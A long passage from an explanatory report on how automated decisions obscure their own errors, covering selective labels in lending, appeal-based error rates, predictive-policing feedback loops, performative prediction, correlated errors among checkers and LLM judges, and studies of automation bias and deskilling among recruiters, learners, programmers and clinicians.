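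Random approval also raises ethical questions, because the lender is experimenting on people who may end up in debt. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) describes a South African lender that tried it. Loan officers sorted the applications they had rejected into hopeless and marginal ones, and a computer randomly selected some of the marginal ones for approval. The officers approved only 53% of those selected, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. The lender did not tell applicants that chance had played a part. It charged an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan was 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

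Six to twelve months later, the applicants the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs than those it had not. They had higher incomes and were less likely to go hungry, but they also reported more depression and stress. The extra loans seem to have made money, though much less than the lender's usual ones. This suggests that senior managers had been right to suspect their branches were too strict. But the lender became part of a bank holding company before it could apply the result to its policy.

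These findings are fairly reassuring about random loans to marginal applicants. They don't extend to applicants the officers thought hopeless, or to decisions where a wrong approval harms someone else. For example, few people would accept a court releasing defendants by lottery to test its risk scores.

The benefits office can check its refusals more easily than a lender can. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist for everyone but stay hidden and outcomes that exist only after acceptance. Loan repayment is the second kind, because it requires a loan. Entitlement to a benefit is the first kind. The hospital porter was either entitled to his supplement or not, whatever the office decided, so an officer can investigate a random sample of refusals without paying randomly chosen applicants.

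When the outcome does depend on approval, researchers have found partial substitutes for a random sample. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses refused mortgage applicants' repayment of other debts, such as car loans. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges. They start with defendants whose outcomes are known because the most lenient judge released them, and have the algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how many of the people released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge went on to fail. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) uses the nearly random assignment of bail judges in New York City to correct for missing outcomes, and the corrected algorithms predicted outcomes more accurately.

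These court methods depend on human judges who disagree with one another. If one model applies the same cut-off to every case, the organisation has no lenient judge to learn from unless it deliberately introduces some variation.

However, automation removes a different obstacle to analysing decisions, which is unrecorded information. A judge may react to something nobody records, such as a defendant's manner in court, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that this limits what an analyst can conclude from the judge's decisions. A scorecard that decides alone uses only recorded data, so the analyst knows exactly why it refused each person.

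### How appeals understate errors

Appeals seem to avoid the problem of missing outcomes, because they come from the people whom the office turned down. Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 of them wrong, always to the claimant's disadvantage. If 10% of the people it wronged appeal, and nobody else does, it receives 50 appeals. If 60% of those succeed, the office corrects 30 decisions. An office that takes successful appeals as its measure of error will then report a rate of 0.3%, when the true rate is 5%:

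visible error rate = true error rate × share of wronged people who appeal × share of appeals that succeed

0.3% = 5% × 10% × 60%

Now suppose the office replaces its paper appeal form with an online account that many claimants cannot open, and only 2% of the people it wronged still appeal. The software is making the same 500 mistakes, but the office receives only 10 appeals, of which 6 succeed. The visible error rate falls by 80%, to 0.06%, which looks like an improvement. The success rate of appeals is still 60%, so it doesn't reveal the problem either.

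If the office makes appealing so easy that 30% of wronged claimants do it, the visible rate triples to 0.9%, even though the office has become better at finding its mistakes. Managers whose superiors judge them by appeal figures therefore have a reason to keep appeals difficult.

The office cannot calculate its error rate from appeals alone, because it doesn't know how many wronged people stayed silent. Appeals also miss errors in the claimant's favour, since nobody appeals against being paid too much. The office can estimate the rate by having officers carefully re-examine a random sample of decisions. If they find 20 errors in 400 decisions, the estimate is 5%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. Since the rate found through appeals is 0.3%, this would mean that appeals correct only about 6% of the office's errors, and the office could track that share over time.

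Appeals are still useful for finding causes. If the arrears rule affects 5 claims in 10,000, a random sample of 400 has less than a one-in-five chance of including any of them. An appeal from the porter, with his payslip attached, could lead an officer straight to the rule.

### Runaway feedback loops

When an organisation uses a model to decide where to look for wrongdoing, its records depend on where it looked before. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this with an imaginary police officer who visits one of two areas each day.

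They represent the police records as an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each area. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the area it stands for and puts the ball back. If he finds a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. Let n be the number of balls for an area and λ the chance that a visit there uncovers a crime. The chance that the next ball added is for area A is then:

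n_A λ_A ÷ (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

To learn the true crime rates, the police would need this to equal λ_A ÷ (λ_A + λ_B), which depends only on the crime rates. The formula also contains the n's because past records determine where the officer goes, and he finds crimes only there.

If visits uncover a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the right split of patrols is about 48% to 52%, but in the model B eventually gets all of them. If the two areas have identical crime rates, the split settles at a random level that depends on how many balls of each colour there were at the start, and the police never learn that the rates are equal.

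Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. One area had 609 past incidents and another had 379. Based on estimates of actual drug use, the first should get 56.7% of patrols, but in the simulation its share rose to 100%.

The loop runs away like this only if all the data come from the officer's own visits and each crime he finds makes another visit to that area more likely. Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive from both areas wherever the officer goes. With reports and discoveries weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives area B 53.6% of patrols in the 10% and 11% example, close to the correct 52.4%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, but reporting varies by area and type of crime. In separate simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the loop seemed to persist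 even with many reported crimes.

The police can correct for the loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover on patrol. If 90% of patrols go to area A, the police ignore 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in area B. The remaining data reflect the difference in crime between the two areas. The police can do this without altering the vendor's software, because it changes only the data they feed in. In the simulations, the patrol shares then moved close to the correct ones.

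All of this comes from models with two areas and a simple count of incidents. A real police force would probably notice that it had stopped visiting half the city. It is harder to notice a milder version, such as a benefits office that keeps checking delivery riders for fraud because most of its past cases involved them.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, patrols affect the records but not the amount of crime. Some decisions change the outcome as well as the records. A bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

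Developers usually choose a model's settings, θ, to make its average error as small as possible on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed population with D(θ), the population that results when an organisation acts on the model with those settings. They define the model's performative risk as:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Here "loss" is a score for how wrong the prediction is in each case. The difficulty is that θ appears twice, so changing the model also changes the people on whom it will be tested. In practice, organisations retrain. They collect data from the population that the current model has produced and choose the settings with the lowest loss on those data:

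next θ = the settings with the lowest average loss on D(current θ)

Retraining is certain to settle if ε < γ ÷ β. Here ε is how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and β is the upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss can change. If the population responds more strongly than this, retraining can fail to settle.

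Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at the ordinary interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises his rate enough to add half a point to his actual risk. The model predicts 10%, so his actual risk becomes 15%. After retraining, the model predicts 15%, which raises his actual risk to 17.5%. With further retraining, the predicted and actual risks both settle at 20%. If the loss is the squared error, γ ÷ β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of actual risk, repeated retraining would raise the prediction until it reached 100%.

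The model's predicted default rate of 20% matches the records exactly, so the model would pass any test of its accuracy on them. But the lender's own pricing causes half of the risk. To discover this, the lender would have to offer the ordinary rate to some randomly chosen borrowers and see how many default.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if retraining leaves it unchanged, and they show that a stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Even the lowest risk does not guarantee good results for borrowers, because it measures only how well the model predicts. In their biased-coin example, the most accurate model exaggerates the bias, because acting on the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

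The idea is older than machine learning. A 2023 survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also called *Performative Prediction*, begins with work from the 1950s by Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon. A prediction can also make itself wrong. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), drivers follow a forecast of the fastest route and the route becomes congested.

How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the response, which these theories cannot determine. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data to simulate borrowers who adjusted their finances to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when borrowers responded weakly and did not settle when they responded strongly, but the researchers chose the strength of the response themselves. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests that organisations judge both how far a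 model could change its surroundings and how serious those changes would be. By that test, a loan model deserves more attention than a model that predicts when a printer will need toner.

### Checks that share a blind spot

An organisation may add a second check to catch what the first one missed. Suppose the benefits office has two checks and each misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the joint figure is:

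p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of errors that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. Out of 500 wrong decisions, a single check would miss 50. An independent second check would reduce that to 5, but the correlated one leaves about 27.

Checks that use the same information tend to miss the same errors. A second program that reads the same payroll feed will also mistake a porter's back pay for a pay rise, even if a different company wrote the program. An officer who phones the porter might find the mistake.

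Researchers have measured the correlation for language models that act as judges, meaning that they check or grade other systems' output. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where k is the number of judges:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

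Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges tested, even when different companies had made the judges. In up to 28% of panel comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a stronger correlation of 0.39, which made nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of these shared errors were of the same kind, with the judges seeing a contradiction where the correct label was something else. A manager who saw all nine agree on one of those items would have had no reason to doubt them.

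Using a different kind of software may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built specifically to make decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such decision model, and sending cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Some of these may not be real errors, because the human raters whose answers were treated as correct sometimes disagreed.

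Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models judging other models' answers marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer. This inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own maker. They recommend calibrating each judge against ground truth. An office with two checks could apply this by planting some known errors and counting how many get past both.

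### The same problems in offices run by people

People caused all of these problems before software did. Bail judges never see what the defendants they jailed would have done if released. A police chief who sends patrols wherever officers made arrests last year follows the same rule as the urn. A bank manager can push a borrower into default by charging him too much. Two caseworkers trained from the same manual will overlook many of the same mistakes.

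Automation can make these problems worse because it works faster and because many organisations can buy the same model. A police chief might revise patrols once a year, but PredPol was designed to revise them daily, so a feedback loop has many more chances to build up before anyone reviews it. If every lender in a town uses the same credit score, an applicant refused by one will probably be refused by the others, and researchers will have fewer of the applicant's other debts to check when judging whether the refusal was a mistake. Similarly, if several benefit agencies relied on one supplier's fraud score, their findings would seem to confirm each other.

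Software also makes some remedies easier. The South African loan officers ignored nearly half of the computer's instructions to approve a marginal applicant, which made the experiment less informative about the people they turned away. A program would approve everyone in the sample and record each person's exact chance of selection. The lender's managers would still have to accept the extra defaults, and someone with the authority to move the cut-off would have to compare it with the results.

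## Experiments on people who check automated decisions

An organisation that automates its decisions usually keeps some people to check the system and take over when it fails. In the benefits office, the six remaining officers do this job. Psychologists first studied this kind of work in factories and aircraft.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people, who usually have to watch the automatic controls and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in takes more skill than usual because the plant is already malfunctioning, but the operator has had little practice while the machine was doing the work.

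An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Unused skills fade, so a former expert who now only watches may perform like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people gain it only by making decisions and seeing the results. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. At manual plants, they sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over without warning lacks that preparation, a difficulty researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem.

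These losses may not show for years. The people who monitored the automated plants of the time used to run plants by hand, and Bainbridge reported a worry that the next generation would lack the skills these systems depended on. The benefits office is in the same position, because its first six exceptions officers are former caseworkers.

Monitoring is difficult even for an expert. Bainbridge cited research showing that people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log does not solve this, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. And if a company installs a computer because the computer decides better than the operator, the operator has no good way to judge whether a particular decision is right.

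Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault they have not thought of. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice with real faults.

She based this argument on earlier studies and ran no experiment of her own. Some of it does not apply to office work, because a benefits officer has days to investigate a claim and does not need fine timing. The points about knowledge and monitoring apply more widely. Almost thirty years later, in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted.

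### Better advice and less effort

Researchers have run experiments on automation bias for decades. *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1998 study in which pilots using automated aids in flight simulators did not consider all the information available to them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asks whether such problems get worse as the automated system gets better.

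In Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, checking takes effort, so people check only when the system's advice leaves them unsure enough. For example, a benefits officer might check a claim only if she is less than 90% sure of the answer. A crude system makes her at least 90% sure about 20 claims in 100. She checks the other 80 herself, so if the system is right about 95% of the 20, one mistake gets through. A better system makes her that sure about 80 claims, and if it is also right about 95% of those, four mistakes get through. Mistakes become rare again only when the system is nearly perfect. In the model, anyone who checks always gets the right answer, which Dell'Acqua acknowledges is a simplification.

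To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He randomly assigned each recruiter one of three AI systems or none, and told those who had one roughly how accurate it was. The recruiters judged 12 practice applications with feedback, then 32 more without it. The results below leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

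| AI given to recruiters | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 85% | 85% | 19 |

The evidence that a better system led to worse decisions is weak. Recruiters with the weaker AI made correct decisions about one percentage point more often than those with the stronger one (p = 0.52, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time). They also scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

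The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so the difference is better explained by the weaker AI making people work harder than by good advice making them less attentive. Recruiters with the 85% system did about two points better than those with no AI, though that difference could also be chance. The data therefore don't support the claim in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none.

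Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as accuracy. One system was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other to have performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone could have changed how carefully people worked.

Collins also observes that the stronger AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, compared with 74% with a recruiter in charge. Collins would therefore remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That conclusion holds as long as the AI's accuracy does not drift, and the experiment did not test whether recruiters would notice if it did.

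These results also don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the recruiters caught. A recruiter could lose accuracy by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and both seem to have happened. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always right rejected about 15% of its recommendations. Planting known errors in the AI's advice would have made it possible to measure the two kinds of mistake separately.

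Bauer and colleagues looked more directly at whether people learn to recognise a system's mistakes. They had 291 people in Britain play an investment game. In each round, four fictional experts predicted whether the market would be high or low. One was right 80% of the time when the hidden economic situation was good and 50% when it was bad, and another had the opposite pattern. Players had to work out from the results whom to trust. About half the players also saw the prediction of a machine-learning model that was right about 85% of the time.

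As the game went on, players who saw the model's predictions overruled them less often, even when the predictions were wrong. Their results improved because they trusted a good model more, and they showed no sign of learning to tell when it was wrong. The players had feedback after every round, which the officers in the benefits office would rarely get.

### When the support stops

Halfway through the game, Bauer and colleagues removed the predictions without warning. Until then, players with predictions had chosen correctly 71.7% of the time, compared with 60.2% for players without them. Afterwards, the players who had lost the predictions chose correctly 61.9% of the time, compared with 65.1% for those who had never had them. Those who had played without predictions from the start had learned something about the experts that the other players had not needed to learn.

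The loss was modest and may have been temporary. The gap was five or six points in the first two of the six games after the withdrawal and about one point in the last. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the players were catching up, although their scores did not rise significantly. The significance test for the overall gap also seems to treat each person's 30 decisions as if 30 different people had made them, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Over the whole experiment, the players who had started with the predictions still scored higher, at 66.8% compared with 62.7%. An employer whose system rarely fails might accept the loss, unless the system fails when mistakes are very expensive.

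About 18 players happened to see a wrong prediction on their first decision. They overruled later predictions more often, and once the predictions stopped, they did about as well as the players who had never had help. The group is too small to rely on, but the result suggests that seeing the system make an early mistake can keep people thinking for themselves.

Experiments with language models have found a similar drop. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants fraction problems. Some had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. The group that had used GPT-5 solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

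Part of that gap came from how the researchers chose whose results to count. They excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still solve three by asking the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiment, using a short test beforehand to decide whom to exclude.

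In the repeat, with 585 people in the analysis, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The average scores were a fifth of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.20), which researchers usually call a small effect. The former AI users still skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference was not statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

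People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. How people used the AI may not explain this difference, because the groups may also have differed in motivation, although they had started with similar scores on the short test. People who had the AI but said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the control group, even though neither group had any help.

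The control group had just practised on 11 or 12 problems that the others could pass to the AI. People don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the gap may mostly reflect what the control group gained from that practice. Annoyance at losing the help could also explain some of the gap, since participants received the same pay however many problems they solved. Either way, these experiments are better evidence that people fail to build a skill than that they lose one they already have.

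The design of the tool can reduce the damage. In the experiment by Bastani and co-authors, learners did worse after losing access to an AI tool that had no safeguards. A version built to act as a tutor did less harm, as Liu and colleagues note.

### Learning a new skill with help

The benefits office will eventually have to train people who have never decided claims by hand. The closest experiment to this is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which Shen and Tamkin (2026) carried out through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. A randomly chosen half could use an assistant, built on the language model GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took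 a quiz without AI.

The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). This is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions, but its true size is uncertain because each group had only 26 people. Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, but 4.15 is about 15% of 27. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts the average scores at around 50% with the assistant and 65% without it.

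The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, which probably helped them learn this skill. This matters for an organisation because the people who check AI-written code particularly need it. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

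In the study, the AI group took slightly less time on average, although the difference was not significant. All of its members finished both tasks, while four people in the other group ran out of time. Some AI users saved little time because they spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. The study therefore did not find that AI made its users slower, though Goedecke notes in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that people were treating it as proof that AI makes its users slower and dumber.

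Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six styles. Four people who had the AI write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the group without AI. Another four, who kept asking the AI to find and fix their mistakes, were the slowest, at 31 minutes, and scored 24%. These groups are very small. Their members also chose their own style, so better programmers may have asked better questions.

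More than half of the participants had programmed for at least seven years, so the study does not show what happens to beginners. Participants took the test straight after the task, so it also does not show what they would have remembered a month later. The study would be hard to repeat without careful supervision, because in an early pilot 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

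The results for beginners are more encouraging. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) compared beginners who had Codex, an early code generator from OpenAI, with beginners who did not. The code written with Codex scored 1.8 times as high for correctness and took 57% as long to write. When the Codex group then worked without it, they did about as well as the other group. A week later they did slightly better on both coding tasks and multiple-choice questions, but the differences were not statistically significant.

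Practice may explain the difference between the two studies. The Codex learners generated code with the AI and then had to modify code by hand, whereas Shen and Tamkin's participants could finish without modifying any by hand. If so, a benefits office could let new officers read the system's suggestion on some claims and have them decide others alone. But the studies also used different tools, tasks and kinds of learner, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

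The evidence on longer periods is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among users with no link to the teams of two elite competitions, but not among users with such a link. Among people who started in the AI era and reached ICPC, a university contest that forbids AI, those who had shifted further towards the pattern tended to perform better without AI than those who had shifted less.

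This is the closest any of these studies comes to statistically clear evidence that AI help improves later unaided work. It does not show that AI caused the improvement, because people had to qualify for the contest without AI, which would exclude those who had used it as a substitute for learning. An employer could similarly test applicants without AI, and would then hire people who had learned well with it. That would protect the skills of the employer's workforce but would not help the applicants it rejected.

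### From one person to an organisation

These experiments support part of the claim that dependence on automated systems can weaken an organisation's ability to see and correct its own behaviour. A person who relies on a system can become less likely to question its mistakes, and someone who lets it do the work may learn less about the task. Both make it harder for an organisation to notice and explain an error. In none of the experiments could participants change a rule, and nobody had to verify a repair, so the experiments did not test those steps of self-correction.

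The experiments are also short. Those on fractions and programming lasted from about 15 minutes to just over an hour, and the participants were mostly strangers working alone. Benefits officers have colleagues, training and years in which to learn or forget. So do the doctors in studies that measured their work with decision tools over months. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar gap in the data on learning. Most large datasets of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

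Small effects on individuals can be harmless in a group. Suppose a faulty rule reaches the exceptions team 30 times a year, and an officer has a 10% chance of recognising the fault each time. The chance that somebody recognises it at least once is:

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If reliance on the system halves each officer's chance of finding the fault to 5%, the team still has a 79% chance of finding it, because repetition makes up for much of the loss. If the team encounters the rule only three times a year, however, its chance also falls by almost half, from 27% to 14%. Reliance on the system should therefore most reduce the detection of rare faults, which are also the least likely to show up in an organisation's overall results.

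The office could recover some of this by having one experienced officer review claims without seeing the system's recommendation. But the calculation treats each check of the rule as independent, whereas officers who all learned the job from the same system would tend to miss the same faults.

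## Measurements in hospitals after decision tools arrived

Hospitals record what happens to thousands of patients a year, so their data can cover much longer periods than an experiment. Researchers have used such data to study whether emergency departments learn less from experience once software advises their staff. They have also studied whether using AI makes specialists worse at finding bowel growths without it.

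### Learning curves in emergency departments

A learning curve shows how results improve as an organisation repeats a task. The result can be the cost of a pizza, as in the stores that Darr, Argote and Epple studied, or an emergency department's mortality, the share of its patients who die. A department usually learns less from each patient than from the one before, so researchers often describe the curve by how much results improve when total experience doubles. Suppose a department has treated 100,000 patients and its mortality is now 10 per 1,000. If each doubling of experience prevents one death per 1,000, mortality will be 9 per 1,000 once the department has treated 200,000 patients and 8 per 1,000 once it has treated 400,000.

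Sundaresan and Guler (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendation Tools and Experiential Learning in Clinical Care*, examined how this curve changed in a sample of Californian emergency departments that adopted clinical decision support systems. These systems give staff recommendations about a patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact. After adoption, the link between accumulated experience and lower mortality became significantly weaker. They submitted the paper in July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, so the result concerns an older kind of software.

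They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how several factors together relate to an outcome. A regression of this kind has roughly the following form:

mortality = department's own level + b₁ × experience + b₂ × adoption + b₃ × (experience × adoption) + other factors

Adoption is 0 before the system arrives and 1 afterwards, so mortality changes by b₁ with each unit of experience before adoption and by b₁ + b₃ afterwards. The b₃ term is the interaction between experience and adoption, and a positive value means a flatter curve. In the invented department, b₁ is −1, so each doubling of experience before adoption prevents 1 death per 1,000. If b₃ is +0.6, a doubling after adoption prevents only 0.4 deaths per 1,000.

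The department's own level, called its fixed effect, accounts for lasting differences between departments, such as one being a trauma centre that receives the worst injuries. The regression therefore mainly compares each department with itself at other times. However, an interaction can bring some differences between departments back into the comparison. Shaver discussed this problem in a 2019 paper that Sundaresan and Guler cite.

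Fixed effects also cannot deal with reasons for adoption that change over time. A department might buy the system because its progress has stalled, and the stall would then look like an effect of the system. Sundaresan and Guler used a control function against this kind of selection. The method has two stages:

1. The researcher predicts which departments adopt and when, usually with the help of something that affects adoption but has no other connection with mortality. A supplier's discount might qualify. The part of adoption that the prediction leaves unexplained should contain the hidden reasons, such as the stall.
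2. The researcher adds this unexplained part to the mortality regression, so that the regression no longer credits the effect of the hidden reasons to the system.

The correction is reliable only if the factor used to make the prediction has no separate connection with mortality. If the supplier offered its discount mainly to struggling hospitals, the discount would have such a connection.

Another difficulty is that departments adopt the system after they have gained some experience, when learning has already slowed. The invented department needed 100,000 more patients for its first improvement and 200,000 more for its second. An analyst who measured learning per patient would find that it had halved, whether or not the department had bought any software. Measuring experience in doublings solves this if each doubling really brings the same improvement. Analysts can check this against departments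 that have not adopted the system, which show how learning slows without it.

Sundaresan and Guler propose that staff retain less knowledge, and retrieve less of what they have, when a system makes recommendations. This resembles the loss of practice in Gerlach and Lange's theory. Mortality figures cannot confirm this explanation, because they do not measure what staff knew.

Sundaresan and Guler expected the harm to learning to be greatest where the work was easy, because staff would rely more on the tool's recommendations. They also expected it to be greater where cases varied little, because such departments have more rigid routines for a new tool to disrupt. They found evidence that task difficulty and task variety both changed the size of the effect. If their reasoning also applies to the benefits office, automation would reduce learning most on ordinary claims, which nobody there reads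 any more.

### Why a flatter curve need not mean more deaths

The regression separates the slope of the curve from its level, and a system can make the slope worse while making the level better. Suppose the invented department's new system immediately prevents two deaths per 1,000, and each doubling of experience then prevents 0.4 instead of 1:

| Patients treated so far | Deaths per 1,000 without the system | Deaths per 1,000 with the system |
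|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 8 |
| 200,000 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 400,000 | 8 | 7.2 |
| 800,000 | 7 | 6.8 |
| 1,600,000 | 6 | 6.4 |

The curves cross at about a million patients. A department that treats 50,000 people a year would take 18 years to reach that number, and until then its patients would be better off with the system.

The curve could even flatten because the system works well. If its recommendations already contain what staff would have learned from their patients, the staff have less to learn. That would be harmless until the system failed or there was a new disease that its designers had not considered.

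Deaths can fall after a hospital adopts such a tool. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* describes research on a system that monitors patients' records for signs of decline. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 New Jersey hospitals, mortality was 23.1% before the system and 18.6% after it. That is a 24% fall in the odds of death. After adjusting for risk, the researchers reported an 18% fall, so differences between the two groups of patients seem to explain about a quarter of the apparent gain. Other improvements in care over the same period could explain some of the remaining fall.

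Hospitals also have to learn to use new software. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2018) reports on a study of electronic health records in which basic functions were associated with slightly higher mortality at first. As those functions matured, mortality fell by 0.09 percentage points per function per year. Researchers who study only the first years after adoption could therefore mistake a difficult transition for a permanent loss of learning.

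### Polish colonoscopies without the AI

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live image. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

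AI tools can raise the adenoma detection rate while they are in use. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a trial with 795 patients at four Danish centres, found a rate of 59.1% with AI and 46.6% without it.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. According to early results in a review, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (95% confidence interval 25.3 to 31.6) to 22.1% (19.0 to 25.3). The difference of 6.3 percentage points was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The widths of the intervals imply about 800 examinations before and 660 after, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 11 points.

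If the AI caused the fall, it may have done so by changing how doctors look at the screen. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for a marker might search less widely when there is none.

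But the study was observational and compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients. In the Norwegian data that Pedersen and colleagues analysed, each extra five years of age raised the odds of finding a polyp of at least 5 millimetres by 17%. If adenomas follow the same pattern, the later patients would have to be about 11 years younger on average for age alone to explain the Polish fall.

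Detection rates also depend on why patients are examined. Norwegian doctors found such polyps in 56% of patients under surveillance after an earlier polyp or cancer and in 30% of those examined because of symptoms. A shift from the first group to the second could explain the Polish fall only if the share under surveillance dropped by about 24 percentage points, which should be easy to see in the clinics' records. A heavier workload would be harder to rule out, since tired or hurried doctors might also miss more polyps.

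*Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a commentary, advises caution about the finding but accepts that AI may change how endoscopists behave. That seems fair, since the finding comes from a single before-and-after comparison.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

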